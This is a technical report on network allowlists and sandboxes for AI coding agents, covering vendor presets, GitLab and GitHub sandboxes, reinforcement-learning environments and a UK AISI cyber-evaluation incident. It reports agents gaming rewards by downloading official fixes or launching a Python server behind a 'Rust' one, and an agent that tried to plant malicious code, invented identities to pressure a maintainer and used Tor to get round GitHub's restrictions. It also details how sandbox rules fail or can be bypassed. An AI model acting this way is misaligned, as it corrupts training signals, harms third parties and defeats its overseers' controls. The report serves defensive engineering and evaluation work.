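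Every model did worse and cost more under the full policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little.

Part of this loss was unavoidable, because the full policy made seven tasks impossible. Six required writing to a protected part of the file system, and one required a file from Hugging Face, which is not on the list. On the other 82 tasks, the average results were:

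| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the drop in success, 5.6 of 7.4 points, came when agents lost administrator rights. The network allowlist was added later along with other restrictions, so its own effect can't be separated, but together they lowered success by only another 1.8 points on average. On this evidence, a default-deny network with a generous allowlist seems to cause few additional task failures. It may still raise costs, since several models' costs rose again at the last step.

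The policy mainly hurt performance on tasks whose official solution no longer worked under it. On the 32 such tasks that remained solvable, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost multiplier was 2.59. On the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, the success rate barely changed. An operator can therefore predict much of the harm by running known solutions under the intended policy before starting any agent.

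The experiment counted blocked actions rather than policy violations. A blocked action need not be misconduct, since an agent that tries to install a package from an unlisted registry is just trying to complete its task. Under the full policy, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records had at least one blocked action. Refused connections made up 90.5% of all blocked actions and occurred in 500 runs, about a quarter, with an average of 10.5 in each of those runs. The team estimated that 62% of refusals were repeat attempts at a destination already blocked in the same run, but some programs retry automatically, so the figure doesn't show that the agents chose to keep trying.

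One run in four triggered the network policy's block, although none of the tasks was an attack on the policy, so an alert on every refusal would mostly flag ordinary work. Podala Narasimha's proposal to treat a sudden rise in refusals as a sign of prompt injection needs a baseline for each kind of task, because a rise may only mean that someone has started a project in a different programming language.

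The results also show that a domain list controls content only loosely. The official solutions to 36 tasks needed the network and used 30 domains in total, 21 of which were not on the list. Only one task became impossible solely because a domain was missing. For every other missing domain, the team found the same or equivalent material on a permitted host. For example, model files from Hugging Face were also available from Amazon storage, and a package from CRAN, the main registry for the R language, was on GitHub.

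This lets developers keep working when a registry is missing, but it also means that an evaluator who blocks a site to keep answers away from a model may miss a copy on a domain that one of the list's wildcards allows. In 13 runs, agents passed the one impossible task by submitting the expected number, even though the policy blocked the dataset they were supposed to count. At least one agent had not obtained or processed the data and may have remembered the answer from training, which no network rule could prevent.

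*Permission Denied* measured how much restrictions interfere with agents' work. Its tests included no hidden instructions or attempts to steal data, so they can't show how many leaks a 205-domain list would stop. The results also come from one benchmark, and other kinds of work may depend more on the network.

### Why presets grow

No vendor fully describes how it decides what to add or remove, so this explanation is an inference. A preset has to work for every user of a product. The spreadsheet agent in the earlier example needs two public package hosts, but other users need hosts for Haskell or Swift. The preset therefore tends to include every host that any of them needs, and each user gets the whole list.

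User complaints lead to additions to an allowlist but not removals. A missing domain makes a build fail with an error that names the domain, and the user knows whom to ask, while a superfluous domain causes no failure. For example, the list that *Permission Denied* used doesn't include CRAN, and in one R task 31 of 36 runs were refused access to its main servers. Real R users in the same position would have good reason to request an entry for CRAN, but no reason to report that the Swift entries were unnecessary.

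Removing an entry is also riskier for the vendor than adding one, because a removal may break the work of a customer the vendor didn't know about. Eight entries in Anthropic's July list were redundant because its wildcards already covered them. For example, the list named three Ubuntu hosts alongside \*.ubuntu.com. These entries were harmless, but they suggest that nobody was regularly pruning the list.

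Vendors' published material partly supports this account. OpenAI says it will keep its preset up to date "based on feedback and as the tooling ecosystem evolves". Docker widened Balanced in version 0.35.0 to include Visual Studio Code domains and all of Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage, where many customers keep files. Between July and November, Anthropic added eight entries to the domain groups it showed in both months, including a wildcard for Cloudflare's storage service.

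Eight telemetry entries disappeared over the same months, so the list did not simply grow. Most were for services that Claude Code itself had used, so Anthropic could know without asking anyone that they were no longer needed. It does not know this about the registries its customers use. Vendors could learn some of this from their proxy logs by counting how many environments contact each listed domain, and then remove the domains that almost nobody uses.

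Other software makers also ask customers to add to their allowlists. Augment Code, which sells a coding assistant, recommends that companies allow a wildcard for its services so that new subdomains work without further changes. CodeRabbit, a code-review tool, tells users of Claude Code on the web to keep the default list and add CodeRabbit's domains, though it prefers exact names to wildcards. Each supplier asks only for access for its own product, but together these requests lengthen the list without removing any of the defaults.

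### The case for a generous default

Vendors have a reasonable argument for preset allowlists. Anthropic says that people who must approve every action start paying less attention to what they approve. In *Beyond permission prompts*, it presents a sandbox with preset limits as a way to let the agent work without constant interruptions. If an allowlist covers ordinary work, users see fewer prompts and are more likely to read the remaining ones carefully.

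A strict default can also lead people to turn off network restrictions entirely. A developer whose first build fails under Locked Down can choose Open from the same menu, which removes far more protection than a long allowlist does. OpenAI says that finding the right domains takes trial and error, which its preset is meant to reduce. Unlike Cursor's open default, even a list of 200 domains blocks most of the internet, including any new domain an attacker registers.

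This is a good argument for having a preset, but it gives less support to a single preset that covers everything. GitHub's *Network Permissions* divides its allowlists by programming language and purpose, so someone writing a workflow can permit Python and leave out the rest. Anthropic also groups domains by purpose in its sandbox for analysing research data, and lets members switch off any group except package management. Claude Code on the web could offer the same choice, since its July documentation already sorted the default list into 17 groups.

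Until then, an operator can treat the preset as a starting point. The University of Cambridge advises its staff to start with Docker's Balanced preset and add domains for each project in a small file kept with the code, where colleagues can see them. That file doesn't show which defaults the project never used. An operator who wants a shorter list can run the project's usual work for a few weeks, compare the allowed requests in the proxy's log with the preset, and limit the project to the domains it contacted. The log may include telemetry and other background traffic, so someone still has to check what each domain was for.

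## GitLab's agent sandbox: who may add a domain, and what happens when protection does not start

A preset gives every customer the same exceptions. A company's security team may want a single list for all projects, while each project needs a few domains of its own. GitLab's Duo Agent Platform lets a company set rules at both levels. It runs each agent job, which GitLab calls a flow, on a runner, a machine set up for automated jobs. Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime (SRT) sandboxes the flow and sends its web requests through a filtering proxy.

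### Fixed destinations, group rules and project rules

GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists four destinations that every sandboxed flow can reach and that nobody can remove: localhost (the flow's own container), host.docker.internal (the machine that hosts the container), the customer's GitLab site, and the Duo Workflow Service (GitLab's service for running agents). The GitLab site is the broadest of the four. On GitLab.com, the hosted version, one domain serves every customer's projects, so allowing it creates the same problem as allowing all of GitHub.

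The next layer is a baseline for all flows. The owner of a top-level group (a folder that holds a company's projects) sets it on GitLab.com, and an administrator sets it on a server the customer runs. Each can list up to 500 allowed and 500 denied domains. A project can add its own rules in `agent-config.yml`. A checkbox in the group's settings controls how much of that file applies. Ticking it selects flexible mode, and clearing it selects strict mode.

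| Setting in the project's file | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed domains | Added to the group's allowed list | Ignored |
| Denied domains | Added to the group's denied list | Added to the group's denied list |
| GitLab's recommended domains | The project's choice overrides the group's | The project can only turn them off |
| Access to all Unix sockets | The project's choice overrides the group's | The project can only turn it off |

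The recommended list has about 170 entries and is off by default. In flexible mode, a project can allow all of them with one line, even if the group left the list off. The socket setting also creates an exception, but without listing a domain. Programs on the same machine use Unix sockets to communicate, so sandboxed code could reach the network through another program that has its own connection.

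If a group owner denies files.example.net, a file-sharing site, and a project then adds that domain to its own allowed list, the domain stays blocked in both strict and flexible mode. In strict mode, GitLab ignores the project's entry. In flexible mode, it merges the lists, so the domain is on both the allowed list and the denied list. According to GitLab, the proxy checks a request against the four fixed destinations, then the denied list, then the allowed list, and refuses anything that matches none of them. It finds files.example.net on the denied list before it reaches the allowed list, and returns error 403.

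Flexible mode still gives the group little control over the domains a project adds, because the group can only blocklist them. An owner who wants to approve every new domain needs strict mode, but must then add each approved domain to the group's list, which opens it to all the group's projects. A project can deny the domains it doesn't need, but few projects have a reason to.

### Exceptions by merge request

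GitLab reads the project's agent configuration file only from the default branch, even when a flow runs from another branch, according to GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax*. An agent that edits the file on its own working branch therefore gains no access until somebody merges the change into the default branch.

A new exception can therefore go through code review, in which colleagues look at a merge request (a proposal to add changes to a branch) before accepting it. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows*, which announces the feature, lists branch protection and merge request approval as its safeguards, but a project has to set these up properly. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* advises projects to prevent direct pushes to the default branch and to require approval from named reviewers for any change to this file. Without such rules,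 one person with write access could add a domain alone.

Review leaves a record of who proposed an exception, who approved it and when. But GitLab documents no way to set an end date for the exception. The file format has no field for an expiry date, an owner or a reason, and GitLab describes none for the group's settings. A developer can write a date in a comment, but GitLab won't act on it. After the merge, every later flow in the project can reach the domain, even if its task doesn't need it, until another change removes the entry.

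Two other settings in the same file can allow far more access than a domain entry. One is the setup script, which installs software before the flow starts. The script runs outside the sandbox and uses the access tokens of whoever triggers the flow, rather than those of whoever wrote it.

The other is the line that selects the container image, because the sandbox applies only if the image contains SRT. GitLab's own complete example of the file sets allowed and denied domains but chooses the standard Python 3.11 image, which does not include SRT, and its setup script doesn't install it. By GitLab's rules, a flow with this configuration would normally run without network restrictions, and a reviewer who checked only the domain lists would miss the problem.

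### When the sandbox does not start

GitLab's sandbox fails open by default, which means the flow runs unprotected if the sandbox cannot start. A system that fails closed would stop the flow instead. The sandbox starts only if the image contains SRT, the session is on a runner, and the job can create user and mount namespaces, the Linux features that give a program its own restricted view of user accounts and files. If any of these conditions is not met, the flow has the same network access as its runner. GitLab writes a warning to the job log, but the flow may still finish normally, and people rarely read the logs of successful jobs.

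The simplest reason for the sandbox not to start is that SRT isn't installed. SRT also depends on three other programs, which a custom image may lack. Two security measures can also disable the sandbox when combined. GitLab offers a hardened image for customers with strict compliance rules, and flows on it run without administrator rights. SRT can then work only if the runner's host lets ordinary users create namespaces, which some administrators forbid as a precaution. A customer with both measures in place would lose the sandbox unless somebody noticed the warning.

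GitLab fails open so that flows keep running. GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026), an incident record, shows that sandboxes do interrupt legitimate work. A change to the agent's default configuration made some flows fail when the sandbox was on, because SRT's proxy does not support WebSockets, a type of long-lived two-way connection. Failing open didn't help, since the sandbox had started correctly and the problem was how the agent used it. GitLab reversed the change and, in the meantime, suggested that users add a setup script to install a particular version of the agent's client. Like an allowed domain, that temporary fix stays in the file until somebody removes it.

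Failing open is a poor choice for a group that relies on the allowlist to protect its code, because the settings page looks the same whether or not the rules are in force. It may have made sense while customers were still moving their images to the sandbox. The sandbox became generally available in GitLab 18.8, but GitLab says it didn't add a setting to make flows fail closed until 19.6. The setting, labeled "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", covers every project in the group, and a project can't turn it off in its configuration file.

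The setting works by looking for a command called `srt` in the job. A project that uses its own image or a setup script controls which program has that name, so GitLab says it cannot guarantee isolation there. The setting will still catch an image without SRT installed, which is probably the most common mistake. It offers less protection against someone who can change the image or the script, which is another reason to require approval for changes to both.

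Before turning the setting on, a group owner should search recent job logs for the warning, because any flow that has been running unprotected will begin to fail. If the owner doesn't find these flows first, their users may ask for the setting to be turned off again.

GitLab also recommends restricting traffic from outside the job, with a firewall on the runner's host or a Kubernetes network policy. These restrictions apply whether or not SRT starts, and a project can't weaken them by changing its image. But setup scripts run on the same machine as the agent and often download packages, so the outer allowlist has to include registries that the agent itself may not need. The customer also has to control the runner to set up these restrictions, and flows on GitLab.com use GitLab's own runners by default.

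### A flow that prints its own evidence

GitLab published a test flow called Sandbox Probe to check which rules are in force. A user starts it by mentioning it in an issue, a discussion page in the project. The agent runs two scripts and posts their output in the issue. One script runs 14 checks, comparing expected results with actual ones, and the other prints the raw output of the commands. The agent neither chooses the checks nor interprets the results, so a model's mistaken summary can't hide a failure.

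The report's first line is ACTIVE or NOT ACTIVE. ACTIVE means that the sandbox's settings exist and that an attempt to write outside the permitted folders failed. The failed write is good evidence that the sandbox is working, because GitLab's default image runs the flow with full administrator rights, which would normally let it write anywhere. If the line is NOT ACTIVE, the remaining results are of little use for judging the sandbox's rules.

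The network checks try five domains through the proxy, each in three ways. GitLab's author ran the probe in both modes on 16 October 2026, and all 14 checks gave the expected results each time. A newer version, run in flexible mode on 17 November, also gave the expected results.

| Domain | Why the test included it | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| gitlab.com | Always allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
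| registry.npmjs.org | On the recommended list | Allowed | Allowed |
| pypi.org | Recommended, but denied by the project | Blocked | Blocked |
| example.com | Allowed only by the project | Allowed | Blocked |
| httpbin.org | On no list | Blocked | Blocked |

The pypi.org result confirms that a denial overrides an allowance when a project denies a recommended domain. The test did not include a group denying a domain that a project allows. The proxy gives the message "blocked-by-allowlist" for every refusal, even when the denied list caused it, so someone investigating a refusal has to check the settings to find out which rule applied.

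Requests to localhost, private network addresses and link-local addresses don't go through the proxy, so the probe doesn't test them. An operator has to test these separately, because internal package servers usually have private addresses and the cloud metadata service has a link-local one. The probe also can't show that a flow is safe with credentials. GitLab's tokens remain available inside the sandbox because the flow needs them.

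Users run the probe from their own copy of GitLab's test project, which deliberately has no custom image or setup script. A good result therefore doesn't show whether protection works in a project that has either. To check such a project, the operator would need to run the same scripts with that project's image, setup script and runner. Users can also replace the five domains with their own and set the expected result for each, so the probe can test a company's actual exceptions.

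### What GitHub's firewall covers

GitHub's equivalent is the Copilot cloud agent, formerly called the Copilot coding agent. As of August 2026, GitHub documented that the agent's firewall applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs commands. The firewall does not cover setup steps or servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It works only inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that it is not a comprehensive security solution. GitHub documented the same limits in April, under the product's earlier name.

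SRT wraps the whole flow, so GitLab's sandbox covers more when it does start. The sandbox blocks a flow's connections to external MCP servers, according to GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode*, a request to reduce confusing error messages.

| What runs | GitLab, with the sandbox active | GitHub's firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that the agent runs | Covered | Covered |
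| Connections to external MCP servers | Blocked unless the policy allows the domain | Not covered |
| Setup before the agent starts | Not covered | Not covered |

The MCP gap matters because the agent can use these servers while it works, so an operator has to review each one as an exception, including what the agent can reach through it. Setup steps are less of a risk because they finish their main work before the agent starts, unless they leave a program running that the agent can use later.

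GitHub's rules also have two layers. An organisation's allowlist applies to all its repositories, and a repository cannot delete entries from it. By default, repository administrators can add their own entries and turn the firewall off. An organisation can lock both settings, but the documented settings include no list of denied domains, so an organisation can't forbid one site while letting repositories add others, as the GitLab group did with files.example.net. GitHub does let an entry specify a path, so a repository can open one folder on a host instead of the whole host.

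When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, a warning in the pull request (GitHub's term for a merge request) shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. Reviewers are much more likely to see this than a line in a job log. GitLab's *Configurable network isolation and user notifications for Duo Agent platform* similarly aims to show users blocked attempts so that they can adjust their configuration. The command helps a reviewer judge whether the task needed the connection, but the quickest way to stop the warning is to add the domain, and neither company's documented settings include a time limit for added domains.

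## Policies set by task and by phase in reinforcement-learning sandboxes

GitLab and GitHub apply a project's network rules to every job until somebody edits them. In reinforcement learning, a program starts each sandbox for a specific task, so the program can set a policy for that task alone and tighten it before the agent begins.

### Many sandboxes and one reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the trainer adjusts the model so that it repeats whatever scored well. Each attempt has to start from the same clean files, so it gets its own sandbox, which the trainer deletes afterwards. In Amazon's training runs, the model usually made eight attempts at each task, and a separate sandbox ran the tests on each result. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 such runs in two weeks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute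 (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single job on DeepSeek's platform may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. The score usually comes from tests, which check whether the code works but not where it came from. If the sandbox can reach a site that holds the official fix, the model can copy that fix and earn the same reward as if it had written the code itself.

*Avalon-M1* gives figures for this effect. Its developer, General Reasoning, audited 66 sessions from one set of programming tasks and found that agents in 24 of them had fetched the repository or the official fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average and the others 0.05, so just over a third of the sessions earned about 87% of the reward. In another set, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores. These samples are too small to give a general rate, but training on such scores would mainly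 have rewarded downloading.

The 24 sessions came after General Reasoning removed an easier way to get the fix, which had been in the version history stored inside the sandbox. Agents then went to GitHub.

As with OpenAI's package server, closing the route later doesn't remove what the model has learned. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) adds that the model retrieves answers more often as training continues, because each success makes the next attempt more likely, and that a model that has learned to do this needs retraining.

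### Rules for the task as well as the host

Some of General Reasoning's environments had to clone repositories, install packages or download trained models. For these, the company gave each sandbox its own policy, which an egress proxy enforces.

A policy begins with an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and HTTP method. Named presets for common registries come next, and a final rule denies everything else. Separate presets cover Python, Ubuntu, JavaScript, Go and Rust packages and Hugging Face's file servers, so a Go task doesn't have to open the Python registry. The proxy decrypts each request to check its path and method. When it refuses a request, it returns a 403 error with the reason, so the program fails immediately instead of waiting for a reply.

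Even if GitHub is blocked, an agent asked to fix a bug can download the maintainers' fix from a package registry that distributes the same code. Suppose the bug is in a Go library at github.com/example/parser, and the sandbox holds the version from just before the maintainers fixed it. The agent needs the library's dependencies, which come from Go's public module proxy. The proxy also supplies any later commit of the library itself, including the fix. Forks, which are copies of the repository under other owners' names, may contain the fix too.

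General Reasoning therefore puts the denials for a task's own code before the Go preset. For the example library, the policy would read:

1. Deny the module proxy's paths for github.com/example/parser.
2. Deny its paths for any other module from the same repository.
3. Deny its paths for each fork, such as github.com/other/parser.
4. Allow the Go preset.
5. Deny everything else.

An earlier rule takes precedence over a later one, so the result depends on where the preset stands:

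| Request from the sandbox | Denials first | Preset first |
|---|---|---|
| A dependency, from the module proxy | Allowed | Allowed |
| A later version of the library, from the module proxy | Denied | Allowed |
| A fork that contains the fix, from the module proxy | Denied | Allowed |
| The repository, from github.com | Denied | Denied |

When the preset comes first, the proxy allows every Go package before it reaches the denials, so they have no effect. The mistake is easy to miss because all five rules are still in the file, dependencies install normally, and a test request to github.com fails as it should. The only symptom may be an unusually high score. Before the agent starts, an operator can catch the mistake by requesting the official fix through every permitted registry and checking that each request fails.

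In Docker's and GitLab's policies, deny rules always override allow rules, so this mistake can't occur. Ordered rules are more flexible because they can permit one address within a denied group. This is useful when thousands of tasks need slightly different policies, but somebody has to check the order.

The same problem arises with other languages, since a later release of a Python library may contain the fix that a task asks for. In Huang and colleagues' sample request, one setting allows the Python registry and another denies the JavaScript registry. These settings are easy to read, but they can't exclude individual packages. General Reasoning's machine-learning environments divide a service by task in another way, allowing model downloads from Hugging Face but denying access to its datasets.

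Even a correct denylist has gaps, because somebody can create a new fork after the operator writes the list, and another package may include a copy of the repaired code. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection, the company that developed Beam, uses a second model after the attempt to examine submissions that pass the tests, and those it classifies as successful hacks earn no reward. This check could catch some copying that the network rules miss, although a downloaded fix may look just like an honest one.

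### Setup, work and grading

A task often needs more access while its environment is being prepared than while the agent is working. General Reasoning lets the environment change a sandbox's policy during its lifetime. The sequence is as follows:

1. The sandbox starts under the setup policy, and trusted scripts clone the repository and install its dependencies.
2. The environment asks the proxy to switch to the agent's policy.
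3. The proxy closes every connection that opened under the old policy, including those still waiting for a reply.
4. The proxy confirms that the new policy is in force.
5. The agent runs its first command.

The third step prevents connections opened during setup from outlasting the switch. A proxy normally decides whether to allow a connection when it opens, so a program left running from setup could keep its connection, and the agent might use that program to fetch material that its own policy denies. Waiting for confirmation prevents the agent's first commands from running under the setup rules.

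Changing the policy doesn't remove anything that setup has already downloaded. *Avalon-M1* reports that in 519 of 2,698 tasks from one coding environment, the finished implementation was still on the repository's main branch inside the sandbox. General Reasoning now rebuilds each repository so that nothing later than the task's starting point is reachable. An operator who permits broad access during setup needs to do a similar clean-up before changing the policy.

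Grading may need a third policy, because some tests use the network. Yan and colleagues graded the official fixes for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 11 fixes received a different verdict when outbound traffic was denied. In training, a correct solution could therefore receive no reward.

Opening the network for grading is risky because the tests run code that the agent wrote, and that code could use the tests' network access to fetch an answer. Allowing access only to the service a test needs would be safer than returning to the setup policy. Replacing the service with a local mock or dropping the task would be safer still.

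Amazon looks for such tasks before training. Its preflight check runs each task under the conditions the training job will use, and requires the official fix to pass and an empty submission to fail. The check uses 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, a small amount for a task the model will attempt many times. In one study, the check excluded a task that didn't work when outbound traffic was denied.

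### Logging without blocking

General Reasoning's proxy also has an audit mode, which logs the requests a policy would deny but lets them through, so an operator can test a new policy without breaking the environment. For the Go task, the operator could run the setup scripts and the official solution in audit mode, then check the log for dependencies missing from the allowlist. The log would also show if the setup scripts download the library itself again, perhaps in a version that contains the fix.

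Audit mode doesn't enforce the default-deny policy, so the mode is unsuitable for attempts that train the model. An agent that downloads the fix still earns the reward, and the trainer can still reinforce the download even though it was logged. Audit mode works best with trusted scripts, or with trial attempts whose scores the operator discards. An empty log also doesn't prove that a policy is strict enough. If the preset comes before the denials, a download of the fix would count as permitted and wouldn't appear among the requests to be denied.

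General Reasoning also searched the records of training sessions for fetches from code hosts and other signs of cheating. It ran these searches every one to three days, covering about 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time, and confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the whole run it made 305 fixes to 114 environments, for all kinds of faults. The company says it first found many types of cheating in these sessions, not in code review. So a policy that passes its trial in audit mode will probably still need changes once training starts.

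### Beam: one policy for different kinds of sandbox

Beam's main training run produced over 100 million attempts in about four weeks, using sandboxes on more than 20 clusters. Reflection first isolated all the sandboxes with gVisor, software that sits between a program and the host's operating system. Some complicated tasks didn't run correctly on gVisor, so Reflection moved them to small virtual machines. The network policy didn't have to change because Reflection enforces it separately from the isolation.

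A component attached to each sandbox receives all the traffic the sandbox sends. It opens its own new connection for permitted traffic and drops or rejects the rest. The decision can depend on the destination, the protocol, the preceding DNS lookup and the server's TLS identity. Permitted connections then travel through a tunnel to an egress service shared by the whole cluster. The tunnel carries the sandbox's identity, so the service can log each request under the sandbox that made it. OpenAI could not trace requests this way in July, when many workloads used one credential for its package server.

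With logs like these, an operator can match a suspicious download to a score. If an attempt at the Go task passes its tests, the operator can check what that sandbox downloaded and discard the reward if the library is among the downloads. But the shared service has its own internet connection, so it needs outbound limits, as a pull-through cache does.

The policy can also redirect requests for a package registry to an internal mirror or to a snapshot, which is a copy of the registry from a chosen date. Reflection describes mirrors and caching as ways to depend less on outside services. A snapshot from before the bug fix could also keep answers away from the agent, because it would contain the dependencies of that time but not the repaired library or any fork with the repair. The operator would not have to list the forks. But tasks have different dates, so the operator would need many snapshots,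 or one from before the earliest fix, which would lack packages that later tasks need.

Reflection removed another exception, the one for container image registries. Some tasks run several containers inside one sandbox, and these would normally download their images from a registry. The host machine now supplies the images as read-only storage, so the sandbox needs neither access to the registry nor credentials for it.

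### Sandman: guards that the workload cannot change

Amazon's service, Sandman, uses a simpler outbound guard that blocks everything a sandbox sends except traffic within the sandbox and replies to incoming requests. It needs no allowlist because the agent's loop runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, and each task's image already contains its software. Without an allowlist, there are no rules to put in the wrong order, but the guard doesn't suit tasks that have to install packages while they run.

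The agent has full administrator rights inside its container, so the guard has to be set up from outside it. *Arctic-SWE* similarly notes that a model can unset proxy settings if they are environment variables. Sandman installs its rules from init containers, which Kubernetes runs to completion before it starts the main container. The init containers have permission to change the network rules, and the agent's container can't alter the rules they install. The guard fails closed, but it depends on the agent being unable to escape its container, since all the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel. Yan and colleagues do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour on the same machine.

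A second guard controls incoming connections. In an earlier version of Sandman, an unrelated pod on the cluster could send commands to sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked. Such a pod could have changed the files in a grading sandbox and so altered the reward. An outbound policy doesn't prevent this, so the service now also requires a separate token for each sandbox.

The guards make sandboxes slower to start. In tests that created one sandbox at a time, the median startup time was 2.2 seconds without guards and 3.7 seconds with both. In bursts of 10,000 requests at the same pace, half the sandboxes were ready after 100 to 104 seconds without guards and after 154 seconds with them, though Amazon ran the guarded burst only once.

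An extra 1.5 seconds across 3.1 million sandboxes would add up to about 1,300 hours of waiting, but the sandboxes start in parallel and training continues in the meantime. In the runs that Amazon traced, waiting for agents' sandboxes took up at most 0.9% of the time per training step. The median start took 17.4 seconds when a machine had to download the task's image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy, so operators who want faster starts would gain more by avoiding downloads than by removing the guards.

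Amazon didn't have the outbound guard from the beginning, and two of its four training campaigns ran without it. Those two campaigns included 48 runs and about 293,000 sandboxes, or 9% of all the sandboxes Amazon counted. These sandboxes could obtain tokens from the cloud metadata service. Amazon chose not to test what the tokens would have given access to.

### Six pods with the wrong label

Amazon labels some pods to show that their outbound traffic is denied, but in a live check, all six pods with this label reached the internet. The provider, the component that creates the pods, had applied the label without installing the guard that blocks outbound traffic. Only a patched version of the provider, from the later campaigns, installed the guard.

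The direct harm was probably slight, because the six pods were only for testing and all 2,540 pods with the same label that were already in that part of the cluster had the guard. But an administrator who listed pods by label would have counted 2,546 as protected and could not have told which six lacked the guard.

The six pods belonged to a preflight check, which is meant to run under the same conditions as training. Because these pods had open internet access, a task whose tests need the network could pass the check and then fail during training, where the guard was active. The trainer would then penalise correct solutions, and the preflight pass would lead investigators to look for causes other than the network.

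A label is text attached to a pod. Kubernetes does not check that the text is true, and the label has no effect unless another program acts on it. A configuration file likewise records only what somebody asked for, so the configuration looks correct both for clusters that accept a network policy without enforcing it and for GitLab's unprotected flows.

General Reasoning had a similar failure with a control on programs. One task asked agents to write a database server in Rust. A jail (a restricted environment for running the finished program) was supposed to stop the server from handing its work to a program in another language. The tool behind the jail could not run with administrator rights inside gVisor, so the jail never started, and the grading program continued without it. General Reasoning discovered this when it found a "Rust" server that launched one written in Python.

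Even so, the company keeps grading when the jail fails, and the grading program reports the failure. The company relies mainly on checks of the source code and the build. If a jail failure stopped grading, an agent with administrator rights could disable the jail on purpose to turn any bad score into an aborted session. Failing closed is therefore safest when the agent can't cause the failure, as with a guard that starts before the agent.

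Amazon changed the provider so that it applies the label only if it also installs the rules, then used test connections and name lookups to confirm that the guard worked. The label is now better evidence that a pod from that provider has the rules, although another program with the right permissions could presumably still apply it to a pod without them.

### Testing each sandbox as it starts

An occasional manual test would easily miss six faulty sandboxes among thousands starting at once. *Arctic-SWE* describes a probe in every sandbox that tries to connect to three cloud metadata addresses. If any of them answers, the run fails before the agent can use the sandbox. The probe would probably have caught Amazon's six pods, because unguarded pods there could reach the metadata service. It would miss a sandbox that blocks those three addresses but leaves the rest of the internet open, so a fuller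 probe would also try an ordinary outside address.

Before grading, Sandman's probe compares eight actual settings, including outbound access, memory and the time limit, with the declared ones. The memory limit differed from the declared value in 116 of 7,514 readings. To test the probe, Amazon declared a wrong time limit and a wrong random seed on 240 pods, and the probe refused them every time. The test did not include a wrong network setting. An operator could test this by starting a few sandboxes without the guard and checking that the probe rejects them.

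The probe has to finish before the agent's first command, because an agent with administrator rights could replace the probe's tools. If the sandbox changes policy between phases, the probe also has to run after the switch to the agent's policy. A test during setup would check the setup rules, which correctly allow some connections that the agent's policy should block.

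## Cyber evaluations run with the internet open, by decision or by mistake

In 2026, two sets of cyber evaluations ran with unrestricted internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed it on purpose in one set, so a network probe at start-up would have found nothing wrong. Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models for the large AI laboratories, built the other set. The laboratories believed the network was closed, and nobody checked.

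Both groups used capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag.

### Open by decision: AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in late July in which seven models made 122 attempts at two cyber ranges, which are realistic simulated networks. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems but not from the internet. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

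AISI gives two reasons for the open connection. The agents had to download tools, and a human attacker would also have internet access, so a test without it might understate what a model can do. AISI says such settings were common practice in testing advanced models.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

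Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These shares are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the open internet connection let agents in one run affect the results of another. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

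The agent's unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert depended on the agent using Tor, which it did to get round restrictions at GitHub. Posting to GitHub over an ordinary connection would have looked much like downloading a tool.

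AISI is correct that no model escaped its sandbox, because the network policy permitted everything the agents did. ComplexDiscovery also distinguishes acting out of scope from escaping. The only limits were in the task prompt. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

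The exception allowed far more access than the agents needed to download tools. Downloading a tool means reading from a few sites, and an offline mirror could have supplied the common tools. The agents could also post code, register accounts and write to strangers. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so its broadest exception was in the tests where agents were trying to break into systems. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough, so the exception stayed the same as the models became more capable.

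AISI is building network controls into its cyber ranges, and its staff will have to justify internet access for an evaluation instead of having it by default. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved within its scope, and monitoring that can block an action during a run.

### Closed on paper: the tests at Irregular

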